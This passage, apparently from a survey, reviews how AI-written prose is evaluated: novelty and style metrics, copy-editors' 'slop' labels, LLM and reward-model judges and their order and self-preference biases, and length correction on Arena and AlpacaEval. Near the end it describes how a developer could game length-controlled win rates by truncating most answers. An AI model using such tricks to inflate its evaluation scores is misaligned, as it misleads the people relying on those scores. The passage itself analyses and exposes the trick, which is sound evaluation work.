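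The writers agreed that most expressions were unremarkable, but agreed little on which ones were novel. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, using a version that assumes raters would agree half the time by chance. They chose it because ordinary kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare. But two raters who each picked 7% of expressions at random would agree 87% of the time and score 0.74 on this version. Ordinary kappa for the writers would be only about 0.15, and no metric could have predicted such inconsistent ratings very well.

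### Grammar, templates and stock phrases

Repetition is easier to measure than originality. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* quotes a machine-written book in which "despite these challenges" appears 16 times and "I began to" more than 50 times. Repeated sentence patterns are harder to spot because the words change. Software can find them by replacing each word with its part of speech and counting how often the resulting sequences, called syntactic templates, recur. For example, "a sense of quiet dread" and "a feeling of deep unease" both become article, noun, preposition, adjective, noun. Another method is to compress the text as a computer file, since repetitive text shrinks more. Neither method can distinguish a habit from deliberate repetition, such as that in a political speech.

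A broader approach is to count many kinds of grammatical features. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) did this for human and machine prose. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they gave each model the opening of a human text, asked for the next 500 words in the same style, and measured 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses (such as "Smiling at the crowd, she left") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often. The journal version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), adds that the differences persist in larger models, so they do not simply reflect a lack of ability.

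People's style also varies from one passage to the next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore measures the gap between human and machine text relative to the usual difference between two consecutive chunks of human writing. Without such a comparison, an evaluator can't tell whether a gap in a grammatical score is unusual.

Changes in grammar may also reveal changes in content. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays used 57 to 90% more adjectives and 40 to 60% fewer pronouns. When people revised the essays, these and other parts of speech typically changed by less than 5%. Some of the pronouns disappeared because the models replaced arguments from the writer's own experience with impersonal ones.

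Lists of overused words come from comparing two collections of text. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They ranked words by log-likelihood, which compares the observed counts O with the counts E that would be expected if the word were equally common in both collections:

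G = 2 × (O1 × ln(O1/E1) + O2 × ln(O2/E2))

Suppose a word appears 10 times in a million words of older papers and 40 times in a million words of newer ones. The expected count is 25 in each, and G is about 19. If the word were equally common in both, G would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

"Utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common, but so did "prompt", because researchers had begun to study prompts. To separate changes of style from changes of subject, Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 paragraphs from the older papers, and checked which words also became more common in the polished versions.

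Such lists work better on large collections than on single texts. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites a finding that words like "delves" reached up to 28 times their expected frequency in biomedical abstracts. This is strong evidence that many authors were using language models, but a single "delves" proves little, since some researchers used the word before ChatGPT existed. The lists also go out of date as developers release new models that overuse different words.

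### Starting from what readers dislike

These metrics all start from something that a computer can count. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, started instead from readers' complaints. "Slop" is a popular term for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. The researchers asked 19 people, mostly from writing and language technology, to define it, and sorted their answers into three themes with seven codes:

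- Information utility covers density, or how much information a text gives for its length, and relevance.
- Information quality covers factuality and bias, which here includes the lack of a point of view where one is needed.
- Style quality covers structure (repetition and formulaic patterns), coherence, and tone, which includes unnatural phrasing, wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary.

This is wider than writing quality, since it includes whether the facts are right.

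Three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, applied the codes to news articles and to short answers to search queries. For each text, they first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the words at fault and assigned one or more codes to each highlighted span. Each editor read 71 articles and 41 answers, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three read.

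The editors agreed fairly well about where the problems were, but hardly at all about which texts were slop. In the news articles, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlighting overlapped with another's, though the calculation also counts text as perfect agreement when neither editor marked it. For the slop labels, kappas were between -0.12 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues attribute this low agreement partly to slop being uncommon, but the editors applied the label to 36% of articles on average, and a statistic less sensitive to rarity reached only 0.21.

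Five codes predicted the overall verdict: density, relevance, bias, coherence and tone. Wordiness and irrelevance counted against news articles, whereas factual and structural problems mattered most in search answers. The predictors also varied by editor. For news articles, density was the only significant predictor of one editor's verdicts, and no code significantly predicted another's.

Relevance, coherence and tone have no reliable automatic metric, so a program that computes every available metric will still miss much of what bothered the editors. Shaib and colleagues combined the available metrics in a statistical model to rank texts by how likely they were to be slop. The model did better than a random ranking, but not well enough to replace the editors. Its average precision was 0.52 for news and 0.55 for search answers, compared with about 0.25 and 0.27 for a random ranking.

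The researchers also compared the number of highlighted problems in each text with a quality score from a model trained on professional edits. They report correlations of 0.48 for news and 0.19 for search answers, and interpret them to mean that quality falls as problems increase. But if higher scores mean better writing, a positive correlation means that texts with more problems scored higher. Either the minus signs are missing or the interpretation is wrong, and the paper doesn't include enough information to tell which. With either sign, the problem count accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the score for news and 4% for search answers.

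### Constructions that may slow readers down

Many people complain that recent AI prose is tiring to read. Clark and colleagues looked for an explanation in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading.

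| Construction | Example from a model | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "leave the job you hate" | The reader gets no signal that a clause is starting |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret a familiar word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The literal meaning doesn't work |
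| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Long gap between related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader has to remember the subject |
| Rare word pair | "Every behavioral test was verified red" | The next word is hard to predict |

The nine most capable models all used lifeless subjects with such verbs, and rare word sequences, more often than people did. Most also had longer gaps between related words, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that". However, the human baseline for lifeless subjects and rare sequences was essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Although these essays had scored 5 or 6 out of 6, an adult professional might also use more rare word sequences than a school student. For conversation, the human baseline was film and television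 subtitles, which are an imperfect match for advice about renting a home.

The researchers also translated each machine-written sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves its meaning while changing its wording. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, so the models could have expressed much the same content more simply. Some decrease was expected, because translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text. The older Llama models' sentences changed much less than the recent models' sentences, which is more informative than the decrease itself. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, which suggests some improvement.

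Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards short, dense wording. In a small test, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn lists of facts into sentences, and penalised longer output. The model learned to leave out the optional "that", including in constructions it hadn't practised. But of four less closely related constructions, only one shifted towards the shorter form, and only when they removed a constraint that kept the model close to its original style.

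The study didn't test how people read the models' text. It shows that the models use constructions that have slowed readers in other texts, but not that people find the models' own text harder. Cekini and colleagues came closer to measuring this by estimating reading times for their news articles and rewrites, using a model trained on eye-tracking records from people reading news, a novel and encyclopaedia-style passages. It predicted 233.4 milliseconds per word for the machine versions and 229.9 for the human ones, an average increase of 1.6%. But the machine versions were shorter, so their predicted total reading time was 1.2% lower.

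These are predictions, and the difference of 3.5 milliseconds is much smaller than the model's typical error of about 15 milliseconds per word. Averaging over 496 pairs reduces random errors but would not remove a consistent error on machine prose, and the researchers never tested the machine prose with real readers.

In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) used predicted eye movements to steer a language model towards easier or harder text, then tracked the eyes of native and non-native English speakers as they read the results. Reading times and the readers' own difficulty ratings both changed as intended, mostly because of word choice. Predicted gaze can therefore indicate how easy a text is to read, though an easy text may still be dull.

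### Describing a style, detecting a machine and predicting a judgment

All of these metrics can describe a style if the texts are similar in length and kind. Grammatical counts are the most useful for this because an editor can work out what to change from a finding like "twice as many participial clauses", but not from a perplexity of 40.

Some of these metrics also help detect machine text. Shaib and colleagues cite two detectors based on word probabilities, DetectGPT and Binoculars, whose developers report a score of 0.95, meaning that the detector would rank one human and one machine text correctly about 95% of the time. Reinhart and colleagues also used their grammatical features to classify texts by source. Overused words are better for estimating how much of a large collection involved AI.

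Text can show signs of machine origin without being badly written. Saakyan and colleagues ran the Pangram detector on their passages, and every machine passage scored 100%. They found no evidence that the scores predicted which passages had more creative expressions. A detector that gives all machine text the same score can't help an evaluator choose the best of it, even if expert readers dislike machine text on average.

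Few of these metrics have been tested against readers' judgments, and those that have been tested predict them only modestly. N-gram novelty is weakly related to what professional writers call creative, and the combined metrics do better than chance at predicting what copy-editors call slop. Readability and variety scores can even favour the text that readers like less. In Miletić and Falk's study, 20 experts in the field rated the paragraphs that GPT-3.5 had polished as more understandable and more exciting overall, even though those paragraphs contained longer words and less varied vocabulary. A Flesch-Kincaid score would have penalised the longer words, which these readers didn't seem to mind, but this was a pilot study and its readers were used to academic prose.

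The quality score trained on professional edits did predict which of Saakyan and colleagues' passages had more creative expressions. However, a score like this has to be learned from human preferences and can't be calculated with a fixed formula.

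## Using a language model or reward model as the judge

An automated judge can replace a panel of readers if it predicts the panel's choices. Current judges usually predict readers' choices better than chance, but a judge that predicts one group's choices well may do no better than chance with another group.

### How each kind works

A prompted LLM judge needs no training, only a description of what to look for, but the wording of the prompt matters. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used models at several stages of training as judges. In a pilot for the paper, asking for the "better" story worked, but asking for the "more creative" one failed.

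A score-only reward model reads one text and outputs one number. Developers usually take a language model, add a layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score, and train it on pairwise preferences. The training minimises a loss based on the Bradley-Terry formula:

loss = -ln(1/(1 + exp(-(s_preferred - s_rejected))))

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred text scores 2 points higher than the other text, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred text's score relative to the other's. A reward model like this scores each text separately, so the order in which the texts are presented can't affect the scores, but the model gives no reasons for them.

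A reasoning reward model writes a critique of both texts and then names the better one. Developers train it to name the text that people preferred. The critique makes some mistakes easier to spot, but the model can write a sensible critique and still choose the wrong text, or choose the right one after a poor critique.

### Swapping the order of the texts

A judge that compares two texts should choose the same one whichever comes first. Evaluators check this by running every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 263 pairs of creative texts. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times in 78.7% of pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 62.0%, GPT-5.2 in 46.0% and Kimi-K2.6 in 10.6%.

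A judge can show no average preference for the first or second text and still change its verdicts when the order is swapped. Suppose it compares 100 pairs in both orders and contradicts itself on 30, choosing whichever text comes first in 15 of them and whichever comes second in the other 15. The first text still wins exactly half the time overall, so the judge appears unbiased. Claude Opus 4.6 may behave somewhat like this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that the first text's share of wins was within half a percentage point of 50%. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested judges on responses containing advertising, the same model changed its verdict in 30 to 32% of swaps.

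Order effects also vary with the material. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall lean towards either position, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text. But *Reliability without Validity* found a lean of only about 4 percentage points for Haiku. An evaluator therefore has to test both orders on the texts that the judge will compare.

Averaging the two orders removes a lean towards one position, but it can't recover a preference from a contradictory pair. Chen and colleagues' scoring in effect counts such a pair as half right. If a judge contradicts itself on a share f of pairs and is right on a share a of the rest, its accuracy is:

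accuracy = f/2 + (1 - f) × a

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an accuracy of 58.4%, which implies that it was right on about 72% of the pairs where it was consistent. Kimi-K2.6 had an accuracy of 55.9%, which implies about 57% on its consistent pairs. Kimi was more consistent but no more accurate, although DeepSeek's consistent verdicts may have been on easier pairs. It makes sense to record contradictory verdicts as ties and report how many there were.

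### Testing for preference for a model's own output

A judge may often pick its own writing because it is biased or because that writing is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which measures bias as how much more often a judge favours its own weak answers than equally weak answers from a similar model.

Another solution is to have other judges evaluate the same text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

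Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found the opposite in a task where judges assessed selections instead of free prose. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. When labels were added, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whoever had really made them. The two results are consistent if a model's prose has stylistic features that the model favours as a judge, even when the prose is unlabelled. In that case, hiding names is necessary when evaluating writing but won't be enough to prevent self-preference.

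One candidate for such a feature is predictability, since a model's own wording is unusually easy for it to predict, but the evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, self-preference remained strong on coding tasks but nearly vanished on health questions. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that later training made models' stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging.

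A general preference for machine writing is a bigger problem for anyone comparing models with people. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five language models. Nobody told the human raters or the LLM judge who wrote each story. On a scale of 1 to 5, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily explain. The LLM judge gave every machine story a 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90.

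The LLM judge gave every machine story full marks, so its scores couldn't rank them. Its scores for the human stories varied but agreed only weakly with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's creativity ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty and originality, while the LLM's were most closely related to elaboration. Asking the judge to compare two stories at a time would have forced it to choose between the machine stories, but it might not have chosen well.

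### Comparing accuracy with human agreement

The most important check of a judge is how often it picks the text that people picked. Guessing between two texts would match people 50% of the time, but even the best possible judge would usually score below 100% because people disagree. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs and every pair is equally hard. Each rater then picks the more popular text about 82% of the time (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70), so a judge that always picked the more popular text would match a single rater only about 82% of the time. An accuracy of 75% would be excellent on such data, but mediocre if the raters nearly always agreed.

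A judge's accuracy also depends on whose preferences it is tested against. The main benchmarks for judges of writing take those preferences from different sources, which explains much of why their results differ.

### Expert edits, and whether the judge detects quality or machine origin

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined 4,729 pairwise judgments from five datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark. Experts made the judgments in four of the datasets, and users of LM Arena, a public website for comparing models, made those in the fifth.

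The researchers also trained reward models on edits by professional writers. The data consisted of 1,282 AI-drafted paragraphs that the professionals had revised, making about eight edits in each. Every paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained ten versions of the reward model on 1,000 of the paragraphs. Some versions learned to pick the edited paragraph from a pair, some to predict the scores, and some to do both. The best version learned both and was built on ModernBERT, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

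| Source and texts compared | Pairs | Best trained model | Pangram (AI detector) | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: human v AI | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice: human v AI and AI v AI | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% |
| LAMP: AI drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| Style Mimic: human v human | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% |
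| LM Arena: AI v AI, crowd votes | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% | 64.3% |

The headline figure of 74.3% weights the five sources equally, although LM Arena has nearly 14 times as many pairs as Art or Artifice. Counting every pair equally gives 70.0%. The researchers also used this benchmark to pick the best of their ten versions, so both figures are probably a little high.

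The largest differences between judges are on Synthetic Mirror. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on only 7.5% of these pairs and chose the machine text in the rest. In one example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a language model rated its own imitation of Annie Ernaux above a passage by Ernaux, judging her descriptions too literal, although she is known for deliberately flat prose. This preference for machine text isn't inevitable, since adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on Synthetic Mirror to 39.5%, and the newer o3 reached 67.7% without examples.

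The trained model's near-perfect score on the same pairs is weaker evidence that it can judge quality than it seems. Pangram, which estimates only whether AI wrote a text, scored 100%, so the experts must have preferred the human text essentially every time. A judge could therefore get full marks by recognising AI prose without assessing its quality. The model could also have learned this shortcut from its training data, because the better paragraph in each pair was the one a person had worked on.

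Results on the other expert datasets suggest that the model learned more than how to detect machine text. Style Mimic contains no machine text, because it pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by writing students. The trained model was right 67.3% of the time on this dataset, while the detector Pangram did no better than chance. The trained model also clearly beat Pangram on the edited drafts, though these were the same kind of text as its training data.

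However, the Style Mimic result is fragile. Seven of the ten versions were trained on the same edits but used Llama 3.1, a much larger model. They scored between 35.6% and 54.3% on Style Mimic, although four of them scored above 99% on Synthetic Mirror. OpenAI's o1, which wasn't trained on the edits, scored 68.7% on Style Mimic. Evidently, training a judge on expert edits doesn't guarantee that it can distinguish good human writing from better human writing.

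The researchers later added human prose to the training data. They gave a score of 10 to each of 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, and 7.5 to each of 80 paragraphs that writing students had published in literary magazines. The retrained model gave passages by 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while passages that language models wrote from short prompts had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Most of those 50 authors weren't in the training data, so the model generalised. But the researchers based the training scores on the writers' reputations, not on anyone's assessment of the paragraphs, and the result partly reflects that decision.

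On LM Arena, the trained model predicted votes no better than chance. Other judges predicted them better, including o3 at 59.6%, so the votes aren't pure noise. The model probably learned a standard that these voters didn't apply, much as expert and lay raters chose differently in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment. LM Arena's voters also respond to things other than prose, such as length and formatting.

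An outside test produced almost the reverse ranking. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on picking the best of four stories in 1,133 sets. The model trained on expert edits was right 24.0% of the time (guessing would give 25%), and GPT-4o 66.3%. But four language models voted on the reference answers, and people then checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. GPT-4o may therefore have scored well partly because its preferences resemble those of other language models. Story length may also have hurt the trained model, which was trained on single paragraphs of at most 400 words.

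An evaluator shouldn't put much weight on small differences in this reward model's scores. When Chakrabarty and colleagues used it to select among revised drafts, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, compared with 80% when the gap was more than 3 points.

### Reddit votes as ground truth

Expert judgments are expensive, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used existing upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users upvote the ones they like. It paired stories and treated the one with more upvotes as better.

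Upvotes depend on more than quality, and Fein and colleagues tried to remove the most obvious distortions. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also required every story to have at least 10 upvotes and the upvotes within a pair to differ by at least 25%. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until it was longer in only half. This left 2,480 test pairs, with stories averaging 550 words, and 43,827 training pairs.

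The filtering affected what the reward model learned. A small model trained on 395,000 lightly filtered pairs, without matched posting times, levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. With matched times but no correction for length, accuracy reached 70%, but the model scored the longer story higher in most cases.

The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of test pairs, while small open models agreed on 56 to 60%. The best models trained on LitBench reached 78%, including one that output only a score and one that answered only "A" or "B". Training a model to write out its reasons before answering lowered agreement to 72%.

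These figures measure how well a judge predicts popularity on one forum. Some of the prompts asked the judge which story would get more Reddit upvotes. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke. That is a reasonable standard for a short story on Reddit but a poor one for a eulogy. The researchers also acknowledge that social motives influence upvotes and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

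The benchmark contains only human stories, so Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on machine-written ones. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked them with the reward model, and showed 46 crowd workers the top-ranked and bottom-ranked story for each prompt. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%, a small gap for stories ranked first and last out of 64. Some of the drop from 78% on the benchmark is because individual choices are noisier than vote totals, but the reward model may also have learned differences between Reddit stories that matter less among machine-written ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

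### Choosing between two machine texts

Most evaluators need to compare one model's output with another's, and a judge can't do this by detecting AI because both texts are machine-written. For this task, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, described in *Beyond Correctness*, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of machine-written texts in genres from poetry to product manuals. They first removed texts with serious errors of grammar or fact. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed which text was better and the scores differed by at least a point.

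Score-only reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and prompted judges averaged 53.9%. The paper's abstract contrasts these averages with 81.8% for "generative reward models", which reason before choosing, but that figure comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs alone. The other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, so the three averaged 67.0%. In Chinese, they averaged 62.1%.

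Reasoning probably doesn't explain the gap. RM-Mistral-7B, a score-only model, scored 62.6% in English, as good as the second-best reasoning model. Among the prompted judges, those designed to reason at length did no better than the others, and the LitBench models did worse when they wrote reasons before judging. These comparisons don't show why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did well.

AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by exactly one point in the eighth. Their averages and standard deviations are also identical. Two unrelated models, one nearly four times the size of the other, are unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving one out raises the score-only average by less than a point, but it weakens the paper's claim that larger reward models do no better, because that claim relies partly on the 27-billion-parameter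 Skywork model.

The second oddity, which affects every judge, is the difference in length between preferred and rejected texts. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long texts account for much of the gap. A judge that always picked the longer text might score well above 50%, but the paper doesn't report that rule's score. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 81.8% comes from favoring longer texts.

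The swings between genres are also less dramatic than they look. The abstract reports that individual models' accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where the percentages suggest a sample of only about 11 pairs, which would mean 2 and 9 correct answers. Random guessing would give a result at least that far from 50% about one time in 15.

### Longer texts, rubrics and reasons

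Chen and colleagues tested newer judges on 263 creative pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The texts averaged about 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With a simple prompt, eight judge configurations averaged 57.7% accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 63.9%, in its reasoning mode. Length didn't seem to be the difficulty, because accuracy on the creative pairs didn't fall as the texts got longer, and some judges did better on the longest. However, the preferred texts in this benchmark tend to be longer, so a bias towards length could have helped the judges.

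Giving the judges a rubric, or list of criteria, raised their average accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%, but made no difference on the creative pairs (57.8%). This may be because a rubric fixes the criteria before anyone has read the text, while a good story may succeed in a way nobody anticipated. Zou and Xu make this argument in a 2026 paper described in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). They train a judge on experts' written reasoning without first turning it into a list of criteria.

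Human reasoning may also help with a flaw in the training of reasoning reward models. Developers usually reward only the final verdict. With two options, a judge whose reasoning is nonsense will still pick the right text half the time, and training then reinforces the nonsense. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the reasoning as well.

They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with critiques by people. From these critiques, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A third model checks each critique that the judge writes against the list. If the critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is:

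q = 2m/(2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is correct, so a persuasive argument for the wrong text adds no bonus.

The method improved the reasons more than the verdicts. With Gemma 3 12B as the judge, 17.1% of correct verdicts on a general test set had unreliable reasons, compared with 25.8% without the bonus. GPT-5.5 decided which reasons were unreliable, so this result depends on another LLM judge. On LitBench, accuracy was 69.6%, barely above the 69.3% for the same model with ordinary preference training. On the LM Arena pairs from the Writing Quality benchmark, accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 61.9% for the best of the simpler methods. Li and colleagues label these pairs "WQ", but the pairs include only the benchmark's crowd votes, so the comparable figure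 for the edit-trained model is 51.0%, not 74.3%.

The human critiques in *EnGRICH* covered code, science and general questions, so critiques by professional writers might improve judgments of prose more. The leading models of autumn 2026 are newer than even recent judges such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and may well be better judges. But o3 and GPT-4o differed by 60 percentage points on the same human and machine texts, so an evaluator who switches to a new judge needs to repeat the checks.

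## Separating length and formatting from prose in preference votes

LM Arena, the website whose crowd votes made up part of the Writing Quality benchmark, mainly uses its votes to rank models on public leaderboards. It began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now called Arena. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking, and a Bradley-Terry model turns those votes into scores.

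These voters wrote the request themselves, so they know what they wanted better than a hired rater would. But nobody pays them to read carefully, and they can quickly see that one answer is longer and has headings, lists and bold type. Those features look like signs of effort and organisation, and sometimes they are. A confident tone may help for a similar reason, since noticing it is easier than checking whether the answer is right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

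Nobody seems to have measured whether Arena voters favor confident answers, but Chen, Chiang and colleagues measured whether they favor cheerful ones in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). They had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. They didn't adjust this win rate for length, so longer answers may account for some of the difference.

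### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

The standard correction estimates how much each of these features affects votes and leaves that part out of the score. It is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. On this scale, the Bradley-Terry model is a subtraction, and style adds extra terms:

log-odds that A beats B = (sA - sB) + g1 × d1 + g2 × d2 + ...

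Each d is a difference in style between the two answers, and each g is the weight that voters give to that difference. LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, used four features in *Does style matter?* (2024): length, headings, lists and bold type. It divided each difference by the two answers' total for that feature, so that 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33.

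The fit estimates the scores and the weights together. It can separate them because the same two models are compared many times, and model A's answer is longer in some comparisons and shorter in others. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the fit attributes the difference to length. The published score uses only sA and sB, so it predicts the vote if both answers had the same length and formatting.

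Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.405. If A's longer answers account for 0.3 of that 0.405, the remaining 0.105 converts back to a win rate of 1/(1 + exp(-0.105)), or about 53%. An evaluator would need nearly 3,000 votes to have a good chance of distinguishing that from 50%.

### What moved in 2024

Length had the largest weight in LMSYS's fit, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that amount would win 56% of votes in an otherwise even contest, while an answer with the same advantage in lists would win less than 51%.

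| Overall rank | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had been tied with much larger ones but fell well behind them. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it climbed only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

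Claude 3 Opus gained more from correcting for formatting than from correcting for length, which seems odd if length matters most. This is partly because long answers tend to have more headings and lists. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so the formatting terms then included some of the effect of length. The regression is better at estimating the combined effect of these features than their separate effects.

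*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had applied a similar correction to an automated judge a few months earlier. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares its answers with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The requested level of detail strongly affected the results. Against its own standard answers, the baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

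They fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction, then set the length difference to zero. This narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rate to between 41.9% and 51.6%. But the win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%, nearly as wide a range in percentage points as before the correction. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a request for detail can produce a better answer as well as a longer one.

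The same version of GPT-4 gained most on the leaderboard. Its standard answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and gained five places. A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The models that fell most were preference-trained open models, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that the models' developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

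After the correction for length, AlpacaEval's ranking correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's, up from 0.94, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation also doesn't show that the corrected ranking was free of length bias, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured long answers too, though probably less than the automated judge did.

Correcting for length can also create new ways to cheat. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only the best at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would do well at normal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, which won 3.7% of comparisons before correction and 25.9% after. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints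 in Instructions* (2024) reports that even without such tricks, a model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write.

### The method and rankings in late 2026

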